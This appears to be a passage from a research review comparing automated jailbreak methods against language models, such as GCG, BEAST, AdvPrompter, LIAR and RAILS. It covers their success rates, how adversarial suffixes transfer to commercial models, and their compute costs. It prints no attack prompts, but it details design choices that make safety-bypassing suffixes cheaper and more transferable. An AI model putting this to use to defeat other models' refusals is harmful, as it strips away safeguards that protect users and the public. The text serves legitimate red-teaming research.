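Adding logits has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, so a token has to be plausible after every request. With two requests, a token with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.2 becomes 80 times as likely as one with 0.5 and 0.001. The sum also exaggerates small preferences. If one token is twice as likely as another after each of ten requests, it becomes 1,024 times as likely in the combined distribution.

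Sadasivan and colleagues made two universal suffixes from the first 20 AdvBench requests, using ten requests for each, and tested them on the next 80. On Vicuna-7B, the suffixes worked on 95% of the requests used in the search and 84% of the new ones. On Vicuna-13B, the rates were 80% and 68%. Running a separate BEAST search for every request had reached 98% on Vicuna-7B, so reusing a suffix on new requests lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points but required no further searching.

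These figures are averages over only two suffixes, scored by a judge that checks for refusal phrases. The new requests came from the same collection as the old ones, so the test doesn't show how well the suffixes would work on very different requests.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested on a much larger scale whether GCG suffixes made for one request also work on others. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four small open models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Transfer was common on Qwen-2.5-3B and rare on Llama-3.2-1B. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

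Similarity between two requests poorly predicted whether a suffix would transfer between them. On Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of success by about 1.9, which would raise a 20% chance to 32%. On Vicuna-13B, the same increase would raise a 20% chance only to 21%. Similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in success on each of the four models.

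### Reusing a trained proposer

Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13B and tested its suffixes on other models, including the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. AdvPrompter got no feedback from these models. The researchers compared its suffixes with universal suffixes that GCG and AutoDAN had found on Vicuna-13B, which had to work on both new requests and a new model.

On 104 AdvBench requests, AdvPrompter did better than the two methods it was compared with on every new target model except Llama-2-7B, which was the hardest to attack. On the two OpenAI models, it led with one attempt per request, and its lead grew with ten attempts.

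Paulus and colleagues attribute this result to AdvPrompter's ability to adapt each suffix to its request. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of adaptation from that of the training or the more natural wording. GCG can also adapt suffixes by running a new search for each request, and suffixes made this way worked on 95.4% of training requests to Vicuna-13B. Sending those suffixes to GPT-4 would have been a fairer test of prompt transfer, although GCG takes far longer to make them.

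### AdvPrompter and LIAR on newer models

Beetham and colleagues compared AdvPrompter with LIAR on four newer targets. They had trained AdvPrompter against Vicuna-7B, but for LIAR they used GPT-2 with no training for the attack and sent its suffixes directly to each target. The table shows ASR@100 in percent.

| Target model | AdvPrompter, trained on Vicuna-7B | LIAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94 | 96 |
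| Qwen2-VL-72B | 59 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 37 |

LIAR's direct access to the target gives it only a limited advantage, because it uses the replies only to check whether any of its 100 suffixes worked, and AdvPrompter also got 100 attempts on each target. The main difference between them is therefore the proposer. On GPT-4.1, AdvPrompter's trained proposer succeeded on 64 of 104 requests and LIAR's GPT-2 on 38, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Training against a small model from 2023 apparently still helped against a commercial model from 2025. On Llama-3.3-70B, the difference is only about two requests.

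Part of AdvPrompter's lead might come from using Llama-2-7B, a larger model than GPT-2. The earlier test of an untrained Llama-2-7B can't rule this out, because the untrained Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 both succeeded on nearly every request to Vicuna-7B. Testing the untrained Llama-2-7B against GPT-4.1 would separate the effect of training from the effect of using a larger model.

The success rates are less reliable than the comparison, because the judge again checks only about the first 30 tokens of each reply for refusal phrases. The table also has no results for requests without a suffix. On Vicuna-7B, sampling 100 replies to each unmodified request gave a success rate of only 6.7%, but the rate may be different on the newer models.

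The 96% success rate on Llama-3.3-70B is particularly surprising because LIAR's GPT-2 suffixes reached only 6.7% on Llama 3 and 18.3% on Llama 3.1. The 70B model may be easier to attack, or more of its apparent successes may come from prompt drift.

The best untrained proposer also depends on the target. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on medical papers had the highest ASR@100 on Vicuna-7B, at 99.0%, but only 1.9% on Llama 3. Megatron-345M, another small language model, reached 95.2% on Vicuna-7B and 14.4% on Llama 3. So the proposer that works best on Vicuna may be a poor choice for another model.

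### What changes when the tokenizer changes

A new target with a different tokenizer may process a sequence of tokens that the search never scored. RAILS, the random search by Nurlanov and colleagues, can deal with this by searching on several models at once. After each random change, it converts the suffix to text, and every source model computes the loss with its own tokenizer. The total loss is

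$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_j w_j\,\mathcal{L}_j$$

where $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the loss on model $j$. The search adjusts the weights $w_j$ as it runs, giving more weight to models that still resist. Suppose the current suffix has a loss of 1 on Vicuna and 4 on Llama 2, and a change would make these 2 and 3. With equal weights, the total wouldn't change. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it falls from 3.4 to 2.8, so the search would prefer the change.

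The researchers measured how much the vocabularies of six tokenizers overlap. The average over all pairs is 49%, but the overlap for a given pair depends on the direction of the comparison. Qwen's vocabulary contains 60% of Llama 2's tokens, while Llama 2's much smaller vocabulary contains only 11% of Qwen's.

Nurlanov and colleagues then measured token consistency, the share of a suffix's tokens under one tokenizer that also appear when another tokenizer splits the same text. If Llama 2's tokenizer produces 20 tokens and 17 of them also appear under Qwen's, the consistency is 85%. Consistency averaged 84.0% for suffixes from searches on several models and 81.1% for suffixes from single-model searches. They conclude that searching on several models finds patterns the models share.

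The gap between 49% and 84% is weak evidence for that conclusion, because suffixes from single-model searches reach 81%. A vocabulary contains many rare tokens, but most text consists largely of common ones that many tokenizers share. Measuring the consistency of ordinary English sentences would show how much of the 84% is due to the attack.

Most of the three-point difference between the two kinds of search comes from Baichuan2's tokenizer, which was neither a source nor a target in the transfer experiments. Without it, the averages are 88.9% and 87.9%.

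### Does a more varied group of source models help?

Nurlanov and colleagues report that using several source models with different tokenizers is the main reason their prompts transfer. The table shows their success rates in percent for each source or group of sources against GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, both from November 2023, and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Source models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
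| Vicuna-7B | 51.2 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 70.7 | 9.8 | 22.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 68.3 | 14.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.2 | 14.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama-2 and Vicuna | 70.7 | 12.2 | 34.1 |
| Vicuna and Qwen | 78.0 | 12.2 | 34.1 |
| Llama-2 and Qwen | 78.0 | 14.6 | 46.3 |
| Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9 | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |

On GPT-3.5 and Gemini, results for the source groups that include Llama-2 support the claim that using more source models helps. But on GPT-4, Llama-2 alone was a slightly better source than Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen together.

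Replacing Llama-2 with Llama-3 in the group of three raised success on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%, but lowered it on GPT-3.5 from 82.9% to 61.0% and on Gemini from 51.2% to 41.5%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same tokenizer, so tokenization can't explain why their results moved in opposite directions. The paper's main comparison uses the better of the two groups' results for each model, so the GPT-4 figure comes from the group with Llama-3 and the other two from the group with Llama-2. The group with Llama-2 scored 12.2% on GPT-4, below the 19.5% listed for GCG's transfer attack.

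The rise on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0% could easily be chance. All the percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 41 requests, so the rise is probably from five successes to nine. The fall on GPT-3.5, from 34 successes to 25, is less likely to be chance.

A matching tokenizer doesn't predict success well either. On these suffixes, at least 99% of the tokens from Qwen's and Llama-3's tokenizers also appear under OpenAI's, compared with about 85% for Llama-2's. Yet as a source of attacks on OpenAI's models, Llama-3 was worse than Llama-2 on GPT-3.5 and equal to it on GPT-4, while Qwen was slightly better than Llama-2 on GPT-3.5 and worse on GPT-4.

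Pairing Llama-2 with Qwen did better than pairing it with Vicuna, which shares Llama-2's tokenizer. But Qwen alone was also a much better source than Vicuna alone, so the improvement may come from the stronger source rather than the different tokenizer. A better test would combine models that do equally well as single sources and vary only whether they share a tokenizer.

The attack also sends up to 20 prompts per request and needs only one to work. If all requests were equally easy and the prompts independent, each prompt would need only an 8.5% chance of success to produce the 82.9% success rate on GPT-3.5, and about 1.2% to produce the 22.0% on GPT-4. RAILS checked its prompts on the source models before sending them, so even prompts that work on open models may rarely work on GPT-4.

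### Shorter suffixes transferred better

When Llama-2-7B was the source model, RAILS suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama-2 itself, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens worked better on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Nurlanov and colleagues suggest that long suffixes overfit by exploiting details of the source model that other models don't share.

A longer suffix gives the search more room to do that. Five tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary allow about $10^{22}$ combinations, and 60 tokens allow about $10^{270}$. However, a long stretch of gibberish could also confuse the new target or contain more places where its tokenizer splits the text differently. Replacing part of a long suffix with random tokens would help separate these explanations. If the original suffix transferred no better than the partly random one, the replaced tokens were probably useful only on the source model.

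### A gradient-based comparison from 2026

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts from gradient-based attacks transfer to other models. They optimised each suffix on Llama-2-7B for 20 requests, then tested it on HarmBench's 200 standard requests and scored the replies with HarmBench's judge. Their method, BOSS, runs ten short GCG searches, continues the four most promising, and chooses the final suffix from all the results. They also tested GJO, a variant of GCG that removes some requirements on the wording of the target's reply. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

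| Model | GCG | GJO | GCG with BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (source) | 43.7 | 64.3 | 78.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.0 | 68.8 | 93.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.8 | 78.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 72.2 | 80.2 | 86.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 49.8 | 66.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 41.7 | 56.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.3 | 63.2 | 80.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.8 | 13.2 | 7.2 |

Suffixes from a small 2023 model can work on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025. (The paper's text names the target as Flash-Lite, a smaller version.) Gemma-7B, an older open model, was much harder to attack, so a newer or closed model is not necessarily more resistant to transfer.

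GCG's suffixes did better on Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen2 than on Llama-2, the model they were made for. A suffix's success can therefore depend more on how easy the target model is to attack than on whether the search used that model. Some of these successes may not be transfer, since a lightly protected model may answer some of the requests without a suffix. In Sadasivan and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B complied with 43% of unmodified AdvBench requests.

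Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes transferred better from the more resistant Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. This could mean that a resistant source produces stronger suffixes, or that Qwen is an easier target. The RAILS results avoid this ambiguity by comparing different sources on the same target, and they suggest that a resistant source may help, but not reliably. Llama-2 was a much better source than Vicuna for attacking Gemini, but Llama-3 was no better than Vicuna for attacking GPT-3.5.

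None of these comparisons includes a target from 2026. Inpainting's 53% on GPT-5 is also evidence of transfer, because its diffusion model writes the prompts without querying the target.

### Why do prompts transfer?

Natural wording may help prompts transfer, since any capable model should understand an ordinary sentence in much the same way. AdvPrompter's lead over universal suffixes fits this explanation. Natural wording isn't necessary, though, because RAILS's suffixes are mostly gibberish and still reached 82.9% on GPT-3.5. Fluency isn't enough either, since GPT-2's fluent suffixes worked on 97% of requests to Vicuna-7B but only 6% to 18% of requests to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. No experiment here changes only a suffix's fluency and measures transfer.

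Models may also share weaknesses because they learned from similar data. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so if this explanation is right, attacks developed on Vicuna should work particularly well on GPT-3.5. In the RAILS results, however, Vicuna tied with Llama-3 as the worst single source. That counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but the four source models differ in much more than their training data. Testing this properly would require training otherwise identical models on data with different amounts of overlap.

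There is more evidence for overfitting. Shorter suffixes transferred better even though they did worse on the source, as expected if longer suffixes overfit. The results for groups of source models also mostly fit this explanation, except those on GPT-4. GJO's looser requirements should also reduce overfitting, and they raised the average success rate on new targets from 52.5% to 59.1%. But success on the source rose much more, from 43.7% to 64.3%, so GJO may transfer better just because it is a better attack overall.

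Ball and colleagues tested a more specific explanation based on the models' internal states. A model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives the refusal direction, $v$. Earlier research had found that adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes the model refuse less. The push of a suffix is

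$$\Delta = a_{\text{request}}\cdot v - a_{\text{request+suffix}}\cdot v$$

where $a$ stands for the activations with and without the suffix. Suppose the activations were only two numbers and $v$ were (4, 0). If a suffix moved a request from (5, 2) to (2, 3), the product with $v$ would fall from 20 to 8, giving a push of 12. The change in the second number, from 2 to 3, is a sideways shift that doesn't affect the push.

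Suffixes were more likely to transfer if they pushed the model strongly away from refusal, or if the request was less aligned with the refusal direction before the suffix was added. Shifts perpendicular to the refusal direction mattered less, and their effect varied between models. The researchers also raised the attack's success rate by modifying it based on these findings, which is stronger evidence than a correlation alone.

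This explanation is compatible with overfitting, since a suffix might push one model away from refusal by exploiting a detail that other models lack. It could also apply to fluent suffixes, but Ball and colleagues studied only GCG suffixes. Researchers could measure how far AdvPrompter and GCG suffixes push models away from refusal, using models that neither attack had used. This would show whether a proposer's more natural wording has a more consistent effect across models.

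## What does the second model cost, and which design choices matter?

A proposer usually adds little to the cost of a search, because the attack runs it once per partial suffix but runs the target once per candidate. The average cost per request has four parts:

$$C = N_p c_p + N_s c_s + N_r c_r + \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{M}$$

The attack makes $N_p$ proposer passes, scores $N_s$ candidates on the target and collects $N_r$ full replies. Each $c$ is the cost of one of these operations. The attacker spreads any training cost over the $M$ requests they want to try.

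Boreiko and colleagues use a standard estimate of compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about four. Scoring a 100-token prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes about 1.4 trillion FLOPs.

With $k_1 = k_2 = 15$ and 40 tokens, BEAST scores 225 candidates in each of 39 rounds, or 8,775 in total. A separate proposer would add 586 passes, one for the first token and 15 in each of the 39 rounds. A proposer as large as the target would account for about 6% of the computation. With a 7-billion-parameter target, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, would account for about 0.1%, and a 70-billion-parameter proposer for 40%. Each proposer pass supplies $k_2$ candidates, so the proposer's computation relative to the target's is roughly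 the ratio of the proposer's size to the target's, divided by $k_2$.

A second model takes a lot of compute when it has to process every candidate separately. In adversarial decoding, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rates the readability of about 8,500 candidates, which takes about as much compute as scoring them on a target of the same size. AdvPrompter's fluency penalty takes much less, because one pass of the base model gives the probability of every possible next token, which covers all 48 candidates.

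LIAR, which samples whole suffixes, spends most of its time generating the target's replies. Beetham and colleagues measured 0.033 seconds for GPT-2 to write a suffix and 1.57 seconds for Vicuna-7B to write a 150-token reply, so the reply takes 98% of the total time. With 32-token replies, the share is still 85%.

The main timing figures for LIAR exclude the time the target model takes to reply. On those figures, LIAR can generate over 10,000 suffixes in the 15 minutes GCG takes to finish its first. If the target also has to answer each suffix in turn, the number falls to about 3,300 with 32-token replies and 550 with 150-token replies.

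### Memory, cached computation and query limits

At 16 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 gigabytes of memory and GPT-2 needs a quarter of a gigabyte. The candidates also take up memory, so a smaller card may have to process them in smaller batches. Sadasivan and colleagues ran BEAST on a 48-gigabyte card because the rival attacks needed one, but they report that it also runs on a 24-gigabyte card in slightly more than a minute.

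A language model's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the text before it, so an attacker who runs the target can store them in a key–value cache and reuse them. Suppose 60 tokens come before the suffix, the suffix has 20 tokens so far, and the closing template and chosen opening add 25 after it. Scoring one more suffix token from scratch means processing 106 tokens. With the cache, the model processes only 26, the new token and the 25 after it.

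GCG benefits less because it can change any token in the suffix, and the model must then recompute everything from that position onwards. With a 20-token suffix, the model recomputes about 36 tokens per candidate on average. The cache also uses memory, about half a megabyte per token for Llama-2-7B. Separate copies for 225 candidates of 106 tokens would need over 12 gigabytes, so an efficient program stores their shared beginning only once.

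For a hosted target, the number of queries can matter more than computation. At a limit of 60 queries per minute, 8,775 scorings would take almost two and a half hours, even at one query each. LIAR's 100 attempts would take less than two minutes, although Beetham and colleagues still list rate limits as a weakness. Under such a limit, extra computation on the attacker's own machine, such as a larger proposer or a proxy that discards candidates, is worthwhile if it saves queries.

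### Does AdvPrompter score 40 times fewer candidates?

Paulus and colleagues calculate that their search evaluates 48 candidates for each new token, a 40-fold reduction from AutoDAN's 2,048. The figure of 48 is correct for the simplest version of the search, which keeps one partial suffix. The default version keeps four partial suffixes and tries 48 next tokens for each, so after the first token it scores 192 candidates per token, about 11 times fewer than AutoDAN.

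The paper also reports a speed-up of about 800 times over AutoDAN, excluding training time. It attributes this to the search, but an 11-fold reduction in candidates can't produce a speed-up that large. The figure fits the trained proposer instead, which writes a suffix in one to two seconds without any search, compared with 22.9 minutes for AutoDAN.

### When does training pay?

Training saves time once the attacker has made more than

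$$M^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{untrained}} - c_{\text{trained}}}$$

attacks, where the two costs in the denominator are per request. Beetham and colleagues list 22 hours of training for AdvPrompter and 15 minutes per request for GCG. If the trained proposer's own running time is negligible, training breaks even after 88 requests. Adding 100 suffixes and 100 replies of 150 tokens for each request raises this to about 108.

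The comparison is reasonable because the two attacks have similar success rates. Across six targets, GCG averaged 86.4% with a separate search for each request, and AdvPrompter averaged 87.0% with 100 attempts.

Paulus and colleagues report shorter training times, averaging 16 hours and 12 minutes for targets with 7 billion parameters. They put GCG at 20.6 minutes per suffix, so the break-even point is 47 requests. But training used two graphics cards, so the break-even point in total card time would be 94 requests if GCG used only one.

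Counting scorings measures computation independently of hardware. A full search takes 5,616 scorings per request, and training repeats it ten times for each of 312 requests, for a total of about 17.5 million scorings. That equals 68 standard GCG runs or about 2,000 full BEAST runs. An attacker who would otherwise use BEAST therefore needs many more requests than one who would use GCG before training saves computation.

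A trained proposer takes longer than LIAR for the same number of attempts, because LIAR needs no training and its smaller proposer generates text faster. Whether the higher success rate justifies the extra time depends on the target model. With 100 attempts, the gain over LIAR was about one percentage point on Vicuna-7B and 25 points on Llama-2-7B.

A published measure of efficiency understates LIAR's speed. Beetham and colleagues divide the total minutes of set-up and suffix generation for 104 requests by the success rate. They report 18.1 for GCG, 19.8 for AdvPrompter and 10.2 for LIAR. The last two values appear to come from adding seconds to minutes, which reproduces both exactly. With consistent units, AdvPrompter's figure is 18.0 and LIAR's is about 0.18. Including LIAR's 32-token replies would raise its figure to about 0.6.

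### Using a small model to discard candidates

Since scoring on the target dominates the cost, the most direct saving is to score fewer candidates there. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, do this with a small "draft" model. The draft model doesn't propose tokens. It filters the 512 candidates that GCG has already made with the target's gradient, so the method speeds up a gradient-based attack. Each step works as follows:

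1. Score all 512 candidates on the draft model, GPT-2.
2. Score 32 of them, chosen at random, on the target. This is the probe set.
3. Compare how the two models rank the probe set and compute an agreement score, $\alpha$.
4. Keep the $(1-\alpha) \times 512/8$ candidates with the lowest loss on the draft model, but at least one.
5. Score these on the target and choose the best candidate from them and the probe set.

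Fewer candidates survive when agreement is higher. GPT-2's average $\alpha$ was 0.45, which leaves 35 candidates, so the target scores about 67 instead of 512. GCQ and PAL always send 32 candidates to the target, however well the proxy agrees with it.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on 100 AdvBench requests, scored by a judge that checks responses for refusal phrases. Simulated annealing is a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

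| Attack | Success rate | Seconds per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69% | 9.2 | – |
| GCG with annealing | 68% | 2.7 | 3.4 times |
| GCG with probe sampling | 81% | 2.6 | 3.5 times |
| GCG with both | 74% | 1.6 | 5.6 times |

The paper's best-known figure for these requests, a 5.6-fold speed-up, therefore includes the effect of annealing, which by itself gives nearly as large a speed-up as probe sampling. On Vicuna-7B, probe sampling alone made GCG 2.1 times faster. It also made two versions of an evolutionary attack 2.3 and 2.5 times faster, so it doesn't depend on gradients and might also speed up BEAST.

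It is less clear how much the agreement score contributes. The published formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{3\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a candidate's two ranks and $k$ is 32. The usual rank correlation has a 6 in place of the 3. With a 3, two unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average, so GPT-2's 0.45 would mean that its ranking was no better than chance. If the code used the usual correlation instead, unrelated rankings would score 0 and 0.45 would mean moderate agreement.

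Agreement also did not predict which draft model would work best. On a separate set of 100 requests, Flan-T5 had the highest average agreement of seven draft models, 0.61, and the lowest success rate, 57%. Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of Llama 2, had the lowest agreement, 0.35, and the highest success rate, 91%. Lower agreement lets more candidates survive, which may partly explain this pattern. With GPT-2, the success rate was 85% when the number of survivors was adjusted at every step and 81% when the method always kept 64 candidates, a difference that could be chance.

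The experiment needs a control in which GCG scores 67 randomly chosen candidates per step. Zhao and colleagues suggest that probe sampling raised the success rate by adding randomness to a greedy search. If so, discarding candidates at random might work nearly as well. The large differences between draft models suggest that the choice of model matters, but only this control would show how much GPT-2's ranking contributes.

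### Why predicting the gradient saves less

Ciosek and colleagues save computation on the backward pass, which they replace with a linear prediction of the gradient from the model's internal state. In their main speed test, the attack directly changes the numbers that represent the input tokens, which a user who can send only text couldn't do. On Qwen3-4B, predicted gradients raised the number of altered inputs per second from 5.1 to 60.5 but lowered the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%. Successful attacks per second therefore rose about 6.3-fold, the 532% increase they report.

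The advantage depends on taking only one step. With ten steps, exact gradients raised the success rate to 35.6%, while predicted gradients lowered it to 3.9%. An attacker also has to fit a new predictor for each model, objective and kind of prompt.

Proposing tokens with a second model instead of the gradient would do little to speed up GCG. Each GCG step needs 513 forward passes, 512 of them to score candidates, and one backward pass, which takes as much computation as two forward passes. Removing the backward pass saves about 0.4% of the computation, whereas probe sampling reduces the scoring, which makes up almost all of it.

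### Beam width

Sadasivan and colleagues raised $k$, which sets both the beam size and the number of tokens tried, from 3 to 15. On Vicuna-7B, this increased BEAST's success rate from 66% to 98% and its running time from ten seconds to 2.65 minutes. The wider search scores 25 times as many candidates but takes only 16 times as long, probably because a graphics card processes large batches more efficiently.

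These results don't show that one wide search is better than several narrow ones. If every request were equally hard and separate runs were independent, four runs with $k = 3$ would succeed on about 99% of requests in 40 seconds. The true figure would be lower because real requests differ in difficulty. A fair test would give both searches the same total time. It would also vary the two parts of $k$, beam width and tokens per suffix, separately, because a wider beam keeps more partial suffixes while more tokens per suffix allow rarer words.

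Paulus and colleagues found that their search worked much better when it kept several partial suffixes instead of one, but they give no figures for the difference. When the trained proposer generated suffixes without a search, using more beams did not improve the results.

### The proposer's size and training data

Beetham and colleagues tested LIAR with several proposers. The table shows some of their success rates with 100 attempts on 104 requests. Two of the proposers are GPT-2 models trained further, one on medical papers and one on instructions.

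| Proposer | Parameters | Seconds per suffix | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.033 | 97.1% | 5.8% | 18.3% |
| GPT-2, medical papers | 124 million | 0.029 | 99.0% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-2, instructions | 124 million | 0.030 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Megatron | 345 million | 0.058 | 95.2% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 0.092 | 89.4% | 8.7% | 11.5% |

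GPT-2 did better than TinyLlama on Vicuna-7B, although TinyLlama is about nine times larger. On Llama 2, TinyLlama did better, with nine successes to GPT-2's six, but that difference could easily be chance. One table in the paper labels TinyLlama as a chat version, so its further training may matter as much as its size.

Larger proposers didn't help on Vicuna-7B either. The base versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 10% to 12% of single attempts, compared with 12.6% for GPT-2, and took about four times as long to generate each suffix. An untrained proposer for this attack therefore doesn't need to be large. This may not hold for a token-by-token search, which uses the proposer's list of likely tokens instead of whole samples.

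The second model's training data may matter more than its size. Further training on medical papers raised GPT-2's success rate for one attempt against Vicuna-7B from 12.6% to 19.7%, without adding parameters. But this version did worse than ordinary GPT-2 against Llama 3.1.

### Should the proposer have had safety training?

The table shows LIAR's success rates against Vicuna-7B with the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B as proposers. These results also come close to the comparison proposed earlier, of a proposer before and after safety training.

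| Proposer | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base | 11.6% | 54.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 32.9% | 40.3% | 41.4% |

The chat version succeeded almost three times as often on the first attempt as the version without chat training, but further attempts hardly helped. If its attempts had been independent, at least one of ten would have succeeded on 98% of requests. It probably wrote nearly the same suffix each time, so when one attempt at a request failed, the others usually failed too. A proposer without chat training is therefore better for an attacker who can make many attempts.

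This comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training, because chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions and write in a particular style. The high rate on the first attempt may also reflect prompt drift, if the safety-trained model steered the text towards something harmless.

Low diversity should be less of a problem in adversarial decoding, which also uses a chat model as the proposer. The search takes the ten most likely tokens at every step, so it tests alternatives the model would rarely choose when writing freely.

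### Temperature and suffix length

Temperature controls how varied a model's samples are. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens and a high one makes the probabilities more even. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first token has a probability of 0.67 at a temperature of 1 and 0.87 at 0.5.

Beetham and colleagues varied GPT-2's temperature in attacks on Vicuna-7B:

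| Temperature | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.6% | 52.4% | 84.6% |
| 0.6 | 15.6% | 62.3% | 99.0% |
| 1 (the default) | 12.2% | 54.5% | 95.2% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 37.7% | 81.7% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 26.3% | 66.4% |

A low temperature was best for one attempt, but a moderate one was best for 100 because it made the attempts different enough for repetition to help. Paulus and colleagues observed a similar pattern with their trained proposer, which wrote the same suffix every time at very low temperatures and suffixes further from what it had learned at high ones.

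At a temperature of 10, GPT-2 samples almost evenly from its 50 most likely tokens. The success rate with 100 attempts was 66.4% at this temperature, compared with 95.2% when GPT-2 sampled from its normal probabilities. GPT-2's ranking therefore helped even within the top 50. This supports using a proposer when sampling whole suffixes, but the experiment didn't test a search that scores every token.

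The same experiment gives another reason to doubt LIAR's reported perplexities. At a temperature of 10, LIAR draws almost evenly from 50 tokens, so the text should have a perplexity of nearly 50 or more under any model, but the paper reports 2.96. The very low perplexity reported for LIAR's ordinary suffixes was therefore probably not calculated in the usual way either.

Lengthening GPT-2's suffixes from 8 to 30 tokens raised the success rate with 100 attempts from 72.1% to 96.2%. Going to 64 tokens lowered it to 93.3% and more than doubled the writing time. In BEAST, every extra token adds 225 scorings, and a 20-token run needs 4,275, less than half as many as a 40-token run. Based on the RAILS results, shorter suffixes may also transfer better.

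Small differences between these experiments mean little. The paper's tables give three success rates for one attempt on Vicuna-7B using GPT-2, 30-token suffixes and a temperature of 1: 7.8%, 12.2% and 12.6%. Some other part of the set-up must have changed, so results are comparable only within the same table.

### Comparing costs across papers

Published running times for GCG differ widely. Beetham and colleagues list 15 minutes per suffix, and Paulus and colleagues list 20.6. At the speed Zhao and colleagues measured on Llama-2-7B, 500 steps would take 77 minutes. The graphics card, batch size, prompt length and stopping rule all affect the time. Some attacks also call a commercial model, which adds fees and waiting time. In the BEAST experiments, GPT-4 calls for an evolutionary attack cost $10.25 for 50 requests, and waiting for the replies took up part of each time limit.

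Measuring compute in FLOPs removes most of the effect of hardware. The estimates below apply the formula used by Boreiko and colleagues to a target with 7 billion parameters. They assume 100-token prompts for scoring, 250 tokens for each prompt and reply in LIAR, and no caching.

| Attack | Work on the target | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR, 100 attempts | 100 replies | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| BEAST, full run | 8,775 scorings | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
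| GCG, 500 steps | 256,000 scorings and 500 gradients | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| RAILS, 400 to 600 rounds | 410,000 to 614,000 scorings | 5.7 to 8.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| AdvPrompter, training only | 17.5 million scorings | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |

In their own comparison, Boreiko and colleagues counted every model that an attack used, including judges, and replaced BEAST's one-minute limit because a time limit prevented comparison with the other attacks. Random search with a template had the best combination of success rate and computation. On Llama-2-7B, its median run took 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. If prompts with the long safety instructions averaged 200 tokens, a full BEAST run would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, so the two attacks would have had similar budgets.

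FLOP counts can leave out work done in advance, such as finding the random search's template and starting suffix. Boreiko and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, looking up a ready-made attack would count as zero FLOPs. Counts from different papers also may not be comparable. Zhao and colleagues report 107 trillion FLOPs for one GCG step on Vicuna-7B, but by the formula above, processing just the 20 suffix tokens of all 512 candidates would take 143 trillion. They must have counted operations differently or reused some of the computation.

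Using fewer FLOPs also doesn't always make an attack proportionally faster. GPT-2 needs about 56 times fewer FLOPs per token than a 7-billion-parameter proposer, but in LIAR it wrote suffixes only 3.5 times faster than base Llama-2-7B. Writing one token at a time leaves much of a graphics card idle, particularly with a small model.
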